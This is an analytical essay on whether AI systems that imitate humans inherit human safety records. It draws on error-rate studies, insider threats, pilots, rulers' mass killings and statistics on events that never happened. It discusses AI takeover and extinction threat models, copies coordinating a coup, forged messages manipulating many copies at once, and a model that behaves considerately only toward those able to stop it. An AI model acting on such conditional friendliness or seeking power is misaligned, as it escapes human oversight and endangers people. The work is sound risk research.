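The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a nominal error probability for each step in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts each probability for the conditions and for the chance that someone catches the error, and combines the probabilities across the steps.

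Suppose an operator has to reopen a valve after maintenance, and this step is one of more than ten on a written list with boxes to tick. The handbook gives a probability of 0.003 that an operator who uses the list properly will skip a given item. For step-by-step work like this, a heavy workload doubles the probability for an experienced operator and quadruples it for someone with less than six months in the job. An emergency that threatens the operator's own safety multiplies it by 5 for the experienced operator and by 10 for the newer one. A colleague who checks the work against a written list misses the error one time in ten.

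| Conditions | Calculation | Chance that the valve stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operator, normal workload, list and checker | 0.003 × 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Experienced operator, heavy workload, list and checker | 0.003 × 2 × 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| New operator, heavy workload, list and checker | 0.003 × 4 × 0.1 | 0.0012 |
| Experienced operator, heavy workload, list but no checker | 0.003 × 2 | 0.006 |
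| Experienced operator, heavy workload, neither list nor checker | 0.05 × 2 | 0.1 |

The last row uses the handbook's figure of 0.05 for operators who don't use a written procedure when they should. Replacing the experienced operator with a new one doubles the risk under a heavy workload, whereas removing the list and the checker multiplies it by 167.

THERP treats time pressure separately when operators have to work out what is wrong. The handbook puts the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event at 10% after 10 minutes, 1% after 20 minutes and 0.1% after 30. It assumes that no crew will diagnose the event within the first minute. For a task that requires continuous judgment under a threat to life, the handbook replaces the multipliers with fixed error probabilities of 0.25 for an experienced operator and 0.5 for a new one.

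The method also allows for errors that tend to occur together. Suppose the plant has two backup valves and the same person reopens both. If the errors were independent, the chance of leaving both shut would be 0.003 × 0.003, or nine in a million. But someone who skips the first may skip the second for the same reason. At the level THERP calls high dependence, the probability of the second error given the first is (1 + 0.003)/2, so the chance of both is about 1,500 in a million. At Three Mile Island, valves on both emergency feedwater lines were in fact shut when the accident began in 1979, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

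### How well the predictions matched real crews

Swain and Guttmann had few records from nuclear plants, so they relied heavily on expert judgment and on data from other kinds of work. They gave their figures wide uncertainty ranges. The range for the 0.003 above is 0.001 to 0.009.

Researchers later tested THERP and other methods in the International HRA Empirical Study, which published its overall lessons in 2014. Teams of analysts predicted how licensed crews would perform in a simulator in Halden, Norway, without seeing the results. In one pair of scenarios, 14 crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. One crew missed the time limit in the simpler version, and seven missed it in the harder version, where a broken steam line and missing radiation readings hid the usual signs.

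The analysts were better at identifying what would make a task difficult than at estimating the probability of error. Teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and many estimates for the hardest actions were too low. In a follow-up study at a US plant's training simulator, several teams applied the same method independently and their answers still differed substantially, so some of the disagreement came from the analysts' own choices.

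Neither study could check the small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, a failure rate as high as 19% is consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For the four crews in the US study, the upper limit is 53%. The simulator results gave some support to the claim that certain conditions make errors much more likely, but almost none to a specific figure such as 0.003. An analyst can get a rate of one in a million by multiplying several such figures, but nobody has observed a rate that low in the people concerned.

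### Safeguards inside the measured rate

Hospitals have counted errors at several stages of blood transfusion. Before a transfusion, someone takes a sample of the patient's blood so that the laboratory can find a match. Dzik and colleagues (2003) surveyed hospitals in ten countries and found that about one sample in 2,000 contained blood from someone other than the patient named on the label. This error can lead a hospital to give a patient blood of an incompatible type, which can be fatal.

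Linden and colleagues (2000), in *Transfusion errors in New York State*, studied ten years of reports that hospitals had to file with the state. Patients received the wrong blood about once in 19,000 units, received incompatible blood about once in 38,000, and died as a result about once in 1.8 million. The figures for samples and units come from different places and have different denominators, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap between the rate of the first mistake and the rate of deaths.

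The gap exists partly because laboratories compare a new sample with the patient's earlier blood type, and nurses check the patient's identity at the bedside. Two people picked at random also often have compatible blood. If a patient still receives incompatible blood, doctors can usually treat the reaction. Hospital staff mislabel samples hundreds of times as often as the final rate of one in 1.8 million, so that rate alone understates how often they make serious mistakes.

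Driving has such safeguards too. When a driver drifts out of her lane, another driver may brake in time, and if he doesn't, an airbag may save her. NHTSA says giving blood to crash victims before they reach the hospital reduces deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37%. Wider use of these transfusions would lower the death rate per mile even if no one drove better.

A measured error rate therefore depends partly on the institution around the person. The people in published records work with checklists, colleagues, limits on working hours, and interlocks, which are devices that physically block a dangerous action. A company that copies the person doesn't automatically copy these safeguards.

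### The rate when someone copies only the person

Suppose the server administrator types a command that would destroy the database and its backups once in 10,000 commands, and a confirmation prompt or a colleague stops 99 of every 100 such commands. Her measured catastrophe rate is one in a million. An assistant that copies her typing exactly, on a system without the prompt or the colleague, has a rate of one in 10,000. At 44,000 commands a year, it would destroy an average of 4.4 databases annually. The theorems about staying close to the human still hold, but the company applied them with r set to one in a million instead of one in 10,000.

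The right value of r depends partly on what the company recorded. Its logs contain everything the administrator typed, including commands she withdrew when the prompt appeared, so the assistant learns to type those commands as often as she did. If the company had trained it only on commands that passed every check, the assistant would have copied the administrator and her safeguards together, and the right r would have been one in a million.

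The best evidence of how often someone would cause harm without a safeguard comes from the mistakes that the safeguard caught. If a confirmation prompt stopped 99 of an operator's dangerous commands and let one through, her company can estimate how often she types them. These counts can err in both directions. They miss mistakes that she noticed and deleted before pressing enter, which would matter if an assistant trained to imitate her were worse at noticing them. They may also exaggerate how careless she would be without the prompt, because people can type faster when they know that something will stop them. She has never worked without the prompt, so her record doesn't show whether she would slow down enough.

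Working hours raise a similar problem. If company rules limit her shifts to ten hours, her logs contain nothing from her thirtieth hour awake. An assistant that runs around the clock will soon have a longer history of continuous work than any in her logs. It doesn't get tired, but a system trained to predict her might predict the mistakes of an exhausted person, and the logs contain no evidence of whether that prediction would be correct.

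Having a second copy check the first restores only some of the protection. If the administrator destroys databases through random slips, a second copy may catch most of them. But if the copies share a false belief, such as that the backup server is an unused test machine, the second will approve what the first proposes. THERP calls this complete dependence and treats the check as adding no protection.

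For most jobs, nobody has published both the number of mistakes that safeguards caught and the number that got through. THERP's figures for the valve suggest that removing a list and a checker could raise an error rate more than a hundredfold, though those figures rest largely on expert judgment. A company that wants to rely on its administrator's record could give the assistant the same prompts, reviewers and permissions she had, and keep the assistant's workload close to hers.

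## Records of deliberate mass harm and of people with great power

The administrator's catastrophe rate also includes the chance that she will destroy the database on purpose. Experience doesn't reduce that risk the way it reduces slips, because an experienced administrator knows which commands would do the most damage. Deliberate harm is harder to study than accidents, since most people never have the means to cause much harm.

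The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* puts the global homicide rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated that about 458,000 people were killed in homicides in 2021. The 2024 rate is about one victim per 20,000 person-years. These figures count victims, but if every victim had a different killer, about one person in 280 would kill someone during a 70-year life at that rate.

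The rate depends heavily on where people live. It was 0.9 per 100,000 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, a twenty-fold difference that is hard to explain by individual character alone.

### Airline pilots

An airline pilot has the means to kill a few hundred people on any working day. On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 was alone in the cockpit when he flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016), the French air accident investigator, BEA, called this a "deliberate and planned action".

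The Germanwings co-pilot had passed medical checks every year. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* reports that he had severe depression in 2008 and 2009. From then on, his medical certificate carried a waiver that would become invalid if he relapsed. He fell ill again in 2014 and kept flying. BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and it criticized German rules that left doctors unsure when they could break confidentiality to protect the public.

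Several other crashes may have been deliberate, but investigators have often disagreed. The review *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* describes the SilkAir and EgyptAir crashes, for example, only as possible murder-suicides. These are the best-known cases from 1980 to 2019:

| Flight | Deaths | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 350, 1982 | 24 | Deliberate; the captain was mentally ill |
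| Royal Air Maroc 630, 1994 | 44 | Moroccan investigators blamed the captain, but a pilots' union disputed this |
| SilkAir 185, 1997 | 104 | Disputed; US investigators thought it deliberate, and Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 217 | Disputed; US investigators blamed the relief copilot's actions, and Egypt blamed a mechanical fault |
| LAM Mozambique 470, 2013 | 33 | Deliberate; the captain was alone in the cockpit |
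| Malaysia Airlines 370, 2014 | 239 | Unknown |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 150 | Deliberate |

The list stops before the crashes of China Eastern 5735 in 2022 and Air India 171 in 2025, in which some people have also suspected a pilot.

Airlines flew very roughly 850 million flights in those forty years. The three established cases amount to about one per 280 million flights, and all seven to about one per 120 million. BEA warned that information on earlier events was limited and hard to get, and that the available data don't give an accurate picture of the risk.

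The figure looks less reassuring per pilot. Assuming an average of 200,000 people worked as airline pilots each year, they worked eight million pilot-years, and between three and seven of them crashed deliberately. That is one per 1.1 to 2.7 million pilot-years. *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety* cites a Swiss rate for 2001 of one homicide-suicide offender per million people. The comparison is crude because the Swiss rate covers the general population, and people who kill themselves and others usually kill relatives rather than strangers. But it gives no sign that screening has made pilots far less likely than the public to commit homicide-suicide, and the main difference is that a pilot can kill 149 other people at once.

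Most pilots who use an aircraft to kill themselves don't kill any passengers. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found nine pilot suicides among 1,746 fatal US accidents over seven years. Only one passenger died in those nine crashes. Six of the nine pilots had told someone they intended to kill themselves.

Crash counts also understate the number of attempts, because a second pilot can intervene. In 2023, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines, and the crew stopped him. On the Germanwings flight, the captain couldn't intervene because he was locked out of the cockpit, behind a door of the kind airlines had reinforced after the hijackings of September 2001 to keep outsiders out.

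### Insiders in weapons and biological laboratories

There are known cases of people misusing their access to nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens, but hardly any estimates of how often this happens. The nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected many of the cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) and in their edited book *Insider Threats* (2017). They report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known. In 2014, someone at the Belgian nuclear reactor Doel 4 drained the oil from its turbine, causing more than $100 million of damage but no release of radiation.

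Bunn and Sagan argue that managers tend to assume their staff are loyal and that background checks will catch anyone who isn't. Organizations also have reasons to keep quiet about insiders they catch. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence of a low rate. Nobody publishes how many people had the access needed to do the same thing.

The anthrax attack of 2001 is the deadliest known case of deliberate harm from a biological laboratory, if the spores did come from one. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI relied partly on genetic similarities between the spores and a flask that Ivins kept, but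 a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Many other people had access to material from the flask, and investigators had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government later paid to settle.

If Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and assuming 10,000 Americans a year had access to such pathogens from 2001 to 2025, the best estimate is one attack per 250,000 person-years. With only one event, the 95% range runs from about one in 45,000 to one in 10 million. If the sender was not an insider, the count of insider attacks is zero.

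Insiders can be far more dangerous when they have other loyalties. Austin Long's chapter in *Insider Threats* covers Afghan soldiers and police who attacked the foreign troops they were supposed to fight alongside. Members of a force of roughly 330,000 carried out more than 40 such attacks in 2012, or about one per 8,000 people. They had rifles, recent grievances and an enemy trying to recruit them. A company can't apply the rate from a quiet laboratory to a copy that will work among people trying to recruit it.

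### Rulers who begin mass killings

Heads of government have more means to kill than any pilot, and researchers have counted how often governments use them. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. In an average year, a new one begins in about 1.4% of countries, or roughly two. The number varies a lot from year to year. None began in 2022, though 20 were still under way at the end of that year, according to the Early Warning Project's *State of the World*.

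That rate includes killings by rebels and militias. It counts campaigns rather than countries, so an armed group that attacks two separate populations gets two entries, according to the Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing*. The count includes deliberate starvation but not accidental deaths in war. The project leaves out killings in other countries, so a ruler who massacres only people abroad doesn't appear.

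Other studies use different criteria. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino, 2016) counts only killings by states and requires 1,000 deaths over the whole episode. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at 25 deaths in a year to include campaigns that someone stopped early, but it requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy or terrorize a whole group. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) counts only atrocities with at least 50,000 civilian deaths.

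| Definition | New episodes per year |
|---|---|
| 25 deaths in a year, by governments or others, with intent to destroy or terrorize a group (Butcher and colleagues, 1946–2017) | 2.8 |
| 1,000 deaths within a year, by governments or others (Early Warning Project) | about 2 |
| 1,000 deaths in total, by a state (Valentino, 1990–2014) | 1.3 |
| A stricter threshold for genocide and political mass murder (Butcher and colleagues, 1946–2017) | 1.2 |
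| 50,000 deaths in total, by governments or others (Conley and Hazlett, since 1945) | 0.6 |

The most useful count for rulers is Valentino's, which lists 32 state mass killings that began from 1990 on, nearly half of them by the end of 1993. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2015) found that none began in 2014. With about 160 countries, that is a rate of 0.8% per country per year from 1990 to 2014. Assuming the average ruler stayed in power for five years, about 800 people ruled in that period and up to 4% of them began a mass killing. The true share is a little lower because some rulers, such as Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, began more than one.

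A government was thus about 160 times as likely to begin killing at least 1,000 people in a given year as an ordinary person is to kill one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a ruler needs generals, soldiers and often militias to carry out a massacre, so the rate partly reflects their behavior. An ordinary person willing to order a massacre also has nobody to carry it out. Still, a company that relied on the homicide rate when giving an AI assistant a government's powers would greatly underestimate the risk.

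### Dangerous people or dangerous positions

People who would kill for power may be unusually keen to get it and good at doing so. Alternatively, power may change what people do, by corrupting them or putting them in situations where killing looks necessary or easy. These explanations have very different implications for an imitator of an ordinary person.

Suppose that one person in a thousand would begin a mass killing if they ruled a country, and that such people are 40 times as likely as others to become rulers. Then about 4% of rulers would begin a mass killing, which is roughly what the record shows. The record would look the same if everyone started out alike and ruling a country gave anyone a 4% chance of beginning a mass killing. But if the administrator's copy ended up in charge of a country, its risk of beginning one would be about one in a thousand in the first case and one in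 25 in the second. The company would have picked the administrator from the general population in either case, so it couldn't use her clean record at work to tell which case was true.

Valentino found that in 44% of mass killings, the country had a new leader in the year before the killing began, compared with 16% in the year before that and 9% in the fifth year before. This pattern fits rulers who were already willing to kill when they took power. If power corrupted people slowly, one would expect more of the killing to come late in a ruler's time in office.

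This could also have other explanations, because new leaders often take over during coups and civil wars, when any ruler would have more enemies and fewer restraints. Butcher and colleagues estimate that each successful coup goes with about four times the odds that a government begins a targeted mass killing that year, but they present this only as an association. A coup brings a ruthless leader to power, creates a crisis and weakens the courts all at once. Valentino's sample of ten high-risk country-years that didn't lead into a mass killing includes two with a new leader, but ten is too few to show much.

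Some cases point clearly to the leader's situation as a cause. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for more than 40 years, and Bashar al-Assad had ruled Syria for more than ten, when their governments began the mass killings that Valentino dates to 2011. He lists mass protests as the main trigger in both. Whatever these men were like, having power doesn't explain why the killings began that year and not earlier, but the threat of losing it might.

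Institutions also matter, though they don't settle the question. Butcher and colleagues' estimates for liberal democracies have enormous margins of error, which usually means that a category contains no cases. This suggests that no liberal democracy's government in their data began such a campaign. Elections may keep dangerous people out of office, or courts and newspapers may stop the ones who get in.

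To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to observe the same people with and without power, or people who were given power without seeking it. Hereditary monarchs come closest, but they grow up expecting to rule. Experimenters can assign small amounts of power at random, but not control of an army. In the historical data, the rate is substantial among people who actually rule, and it rises in crises. These data don't establish what a randomly chosen person would do in the same office.

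### Arkhipov and Petrov

Two Soviet officers are the usual examples of people who could have helped start a nuclear war and refused, though both stories have been exaggerated in retelling.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Svetlana Savranskaya examined the Soviet sources in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The story of the torpedo comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow and, in stifling heat, ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then talked to Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. The commander of another submarine doubted that Savitsky had given the order at all. Orlov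 described no vote, so his account doesn't support the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo and only Arkhipov voted no.

In a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive later published in English, Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. US aircraft flew low over it and fired past it. He thought a startled commander could easily have dived, assumed that war had begun and used his weapons.

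Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center on 26 September 1983 when its satellites signaled that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, which turned out to have been triggered by sunlight on high clouds. Petrov had neither the means nor the authority to launch anything himself. His report made a Soviet launch less likely, but nobody knows by how much. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Soviet nuclear forces, has argued that a warning from the satellites alone probably wouldn't have led to a launch, since commanders would have looked for confirmation from other sources.

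These cases are some evidence that people hold back when the stakes are enormous. Petrov distrusted the new warning system, and he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. But he also said he doubted that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, would have done the same. If Orlov's memory is right, Savitsky, a qualified officer whom the navy had trusted with a nuclear weapon, came close to using it. An imitator trained on Savitsky would need someone like Arkhipov to restrain it, and one trained on a duty officer other than Petrov might have reported an attack.

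The two cases also don't give a rate. They are famous because someone noticed the danger and later spoke about it, and there is no count of the other times an officer received a frightening signal and had to decide what it meant.

### When ordinary people get sudden power

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that researchers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* defines Dai's term "human safety problem" as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem. Just as a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, a person whose moral judgment developed among neighbors and colleagues may behave badly, or almost at random, if she suddenly gets enormous power.

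Wei Dai was concerned about people who mean no harm as well as those who do. He thought an AI that sincerely tried to help its users might give them power faster than they could mature morally, or offer them something much more addictive than video games. It might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people could deliberately use their own AIs to produce such arguments, and he thought they would have an advantage, because it is easier to test whether someone has accepted an idea than whether she was right to accept it.

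One reply was that even if people's gut feelings are useless in a strange situation, they can use explicit reasoning to recognize that it is strange, and that such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones where humans evolved. Wei Dai partly agreed but answered that reasoning also goes wrong, especially over short periods, and that it might lead only a small minority to the right answer in the end. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had already exploited such weaknesses in others.

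Another critic argued, contrary to Wei Dai, that reflection is the danger and instinct is the check on it. For example, someone's theory of society might require killing a whole class of people, while her instincts tell her not to. Wei Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. He asked whether anyone would trust that person's instincts to decide if it was acceptable to switch off a computer game in which seemingly conscious creatures had accidentally evolved. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other, though both can err in the same direction.

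Some researchers agreed that people behave badly in some situations but thought this problem could wait and was separate from getting an AI to do what its users intend. Others hoped to train the people who supervise an AI to be more cautious. The problem is harder to postpone for an AI that imitates people, because the whole argument for its safety is that the people it imitates are safe.

The records of pilots and rulers each test only part of Wei Dai's claim. Airline pilots hold power over hundreds of lives and almost never abuse it, but they train for years, hold that power for only a few hours at a time, and would die with their passengers in a deliberate crash. Rulers commit mass killings at a high rate, and some of them do get power suddenly, but most of them wanted the job.

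Issawiki also quotes a more pessimistic view, that human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with people of similar power and often breaks down when someone gets much more power. If so, the administrator would have been friendly throughout the ten years of the company's logs, because she always had a manager and colleagues. A model that learned "be considerate" and a model that learned "be considerate to people who can stop you" would predict every command in those logs equally well.

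## What can be inferred from catastrophes that never happened

Nobody has ever caused human extinction, so we can't estimate how often humans would cause it by counting cases. Cohen and Hutter still argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they think very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that made everyone defenseless and then killed them or let them die would be unlike any human in both respects, and so an extremely poor imitation. They expect an advanced imitator to be a good one.

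Cohen and Hutter spend the rest of their paper answering six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Most of these involve a goal-seeking part of the system seizing control of its behavior, and the answers mainly concern how such systems learn. One answer depends on what people can do. If an imitator were asked to continue a story in which a superintelligent AI conquers the world, they reply, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a conquest but don't know how to carry one out.

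Their conclusion covers extinction caused by a system that has taken total control, but not tyranny or a massacre that leaves survivors. They concede that one of their six answers is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends partly on the design of the neural network. They also exclude systems trained to plan over long periods and to be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious danger.

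### Two claims about people

No human has ever controlled humanity, but many conquerors took as much as they could reach and stopped only when armies, distance or death stopped them. An imitator that copied such a person's attempts with better means might succeed. Cohen and colleagues' safety result for a cautious imitator therefore assumes that demonstrators never *attempt* the forbidden act, which is harder to establish than that they never succeeded at it.

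Researchers disagree about whether an imitator would have better means than the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation learning to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers train on almost everything people have written, so one system could draw on more knowledge than any single person has. It could also use software tools, work much faster and run as many copies. Both papers could be right, because a copy of the server administrator might be no cleverer than she is, but a million copies working day and night could do things she never could.

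The claim that few people would accept extinction has a different kind of support. The probability that a person takes control and then ends humanity is

$$P(\text{control}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{control}).$$

There is some historical evidence about the first factor but no direct evidence about the second, because nobody has ever been in that position. The case for thinking the second factor is small rests on common knowledge about people. Nearly all of them love someone, and even tyrants usually want people to rule.

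That is a good reason to expect a low probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is one in a million rather than one in a hundred. One exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader preached that the world was about to end, and the cult tried to make biological weapons. Someone who would never choose extinction might also risk it to keep power.

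### The rule of three

A clean record does put an upper limit on a rate, provided that someone can count the occasions on which the event could have happened. Suppose it has probability p on each of n independent occasions. As with the clean runs in *SPoRt*, the 95% limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, is one in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

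For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

The limit can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. Suppose a company's new procedure for restoring its database has worked all 100 times, while the old procedure failed 20 times in 1,000. The upper limit on the new procedure's failure rate is 3%, and the old one's failure rate is 2%. A manager who compared those two figures would keep the old procedure, although the new one may well be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in this way when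 people use them in later decisions.

Adding the limits for several kinds of disaster gives a total that is too pessimistic, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out for combined probabilities. If none of ten kinds of disaster has happened in 1,000 years, the rule gives each a limit of 0.3% a year, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But applying the rule to the ten as a group gives a limit of only 0.3% a year for all of them together.

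The alternative is to start from a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before seeing the record, and update it. When the record contains no catastrophes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1 in 2,000. Both priors are meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using background knowledge instead, which for extinction would include what people know about one another's wishes.

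### How far a car must drive

Driverless cars show how much exposure is needed to establish a low limit. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Dividing three by the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, gives 275 million miles without a death. That is slightly more than Waymo's whole driverless fleet had covered by June 2026. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years.

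Measuring the rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would need about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to reach that number of deaths.

A safety researcher objected to this way of posing the problem in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued that engineers know more about a car than its mileage, so they should ask how much the failure-free miles add to the confidence they already had. He also noted that the calculation assumes nothing changes, so that all past driving is relevant to future driving. That assumption is doubtful when a car's software is updated, and much more doubtful when a copy of an administrator is put in charge of a government.

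### Counting the occasions for extinction

The rule of three gives very different limits for extinction depending on what counts as an occasion. The counts below are rough and based on the assumptions that 100 billion humans have ever been born and that the average life lasted 30 years. The people counted as having the means to kill on an enormous scale are the leaders of the United States and of the Soviet Union or Russia since 1949, the first year both countries had nuclear weapons.

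| What counts as one occasion | Assumed number | 95% upper limit on the chance of causing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A human life | 100 billion | 1 in 33 billion |
| A year of anyone's life | 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| A leader with a large nuclear arsenal | 25 | 11% |
| A year in office for such a leader | 150 | 2% |
| A person with total control over humanity | 0 | no limit |

The upper limits on the chance of ending humanity, per life and per leader, both come from the fact that nobody has done it. If 25 people each had an 11% chance of ending humanity and everyone else had none, the average over 100 billion people would be about one in 35 billion, because almost none of them ever had the means.

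Even the figures for leaders may overstate the evidence. A nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and if it wouldn't, these 25 people never had the means to do so either. Their decisions also weren't independent trials, since each faced rivals who could retaliate. Someone with total control wouldn't face that restraint, but would also have much less reason to start a war. Nobody knows how many people have had the skill and equipment to make a pandemic pathogen.

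Which row applies to an imitator depends on what the company lets it do. If the company puts a copy of the administrator in charge of the world, n is zero, because the administrator has never held that position. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^0, which is 1 whatever p is, so the record is no evidence about p.

### A million copies at ten times the speed

Suppose people in a position to cause some catastrophe do so at a rate of one in ten million (10^−7) per person-year. If 1,000 people hold such positions at any time, a catastrophe would happen once every 10,000 years on average, and most civilizations would never see one.

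Now a company runs a million copies of such a person in the same position, each working at ten times human speed. Together they do ten million person-years of work in a calendar year, so

$$10^{-7} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 1 \text{ expected catastrophe a year.}$$

If the copies' failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the first year is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

The company could hardly have confirmed the rate beforehand. Showing that it is below 10^−7 takes about 30 million person-years without a catastrophe, which 1,000 people would need 30,000 years to accumulate. The copies would do that much work in three years, but at a rate of 10^−7 they would be expected to cause three catastrophes in that time. Even under the lowest limit in the table, one in a trillion per person-year, this fleet could still have up to a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction each year.

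The factor of ten for speed assumes that the risk grows with the number of decisions. That seems right for slips and for temptations that arise during the work. It may be wrong for a danger that depends on elapsed time, such as an international crisis that lasts two weeks regardless of how fast people think.

### When the copies are all the same person

An average of 10^−7 per year doesn't show how the risk is spread among people. The average would be the same if everyone were equally dangerous, or if one person in 10,000 would cause the catastrophe at a rate of one in 1,000 per year and everyone else never would.

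In the second case, the risk depends heavily on whom the company copies. If it copies a million different people chosen at random, about 100 of the copies will be dangerous. At ten times human speed, each of these has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe in a year, so the expected number of catastrophes is one and the chance of at least one is again 63%.

If it instead makes a million copies of one person chosen at random, there is a 99.99% chance that she and all her copies are safe. In the other 0.01% of cases she is dangerous, and her copies would be expected to cause 10,000 catastrophes a year. The average is still one catastrophe a year. But if the catastrophe is extinction, which can happen only once, the chance of it happening in the first year falls from 63% to 0.01%.

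Copying one person looks worse if the catastrophe needs accomplices. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 willing participants. Among a million different people, only about 100 would be willing, so the coup would fail. If the million were all copies of one dangerous person, all of them would be willing, and they may not even need to ask each other. Human institutions get much of their safety from the fact that a person who plans something terrible usually has to involve someone who objects.

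Copies of a well-meaning person can also fail together, which the independent-failure calculation does not account for. If a forged message would persuade the administrator that the backups are infected and must be deleted, it may persuade every copy that receives it. An attacker could try thousands of messages on one stolen copy and then send the most persuasive one to all the others.

Screening the demonstrator matters much more than it would if everyone carried the same small risk, but a clean record is a poor way to screen. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of not causing it in ten years. Ten clean years would therefore lower the company's estimate of the chance that the demonstrator is dangerous only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,100.

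A psychological test that caught nine dangerous people in ten would cut the risk by a factor of about ten. But to measure that rate, its designers would need a large group of people they already knew to be dangerous. A company with a single demonstrator could at least investigate her far more thoroughly than employers investigate new staff. But a model trained on almost everything people have written has a great many dangerous people among its unscreened demonstrators.

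### The extinctions nobody could have recorded

All these limits depend on treating humanity's survival as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers and scientists think that is a mistake, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the best-known version of this argument. They were concerned mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of such a disaster in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Someone who is alive afterwards should expect a disaster in the past with probability

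$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

In their example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 0.1. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those. People also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Of the 110 planets with people to study the rocks, only ten, or one in 11, show signs of an eruption. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. *Anthropic shadow* is the name for the range of disasters that this effect hides.

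As Q falls toward zero, the underestimate grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. The underestimate is small for disasters that people usually survive. For example, if P is 1% and Q is 90%, the true chance is only 1.11 times the apparent one.

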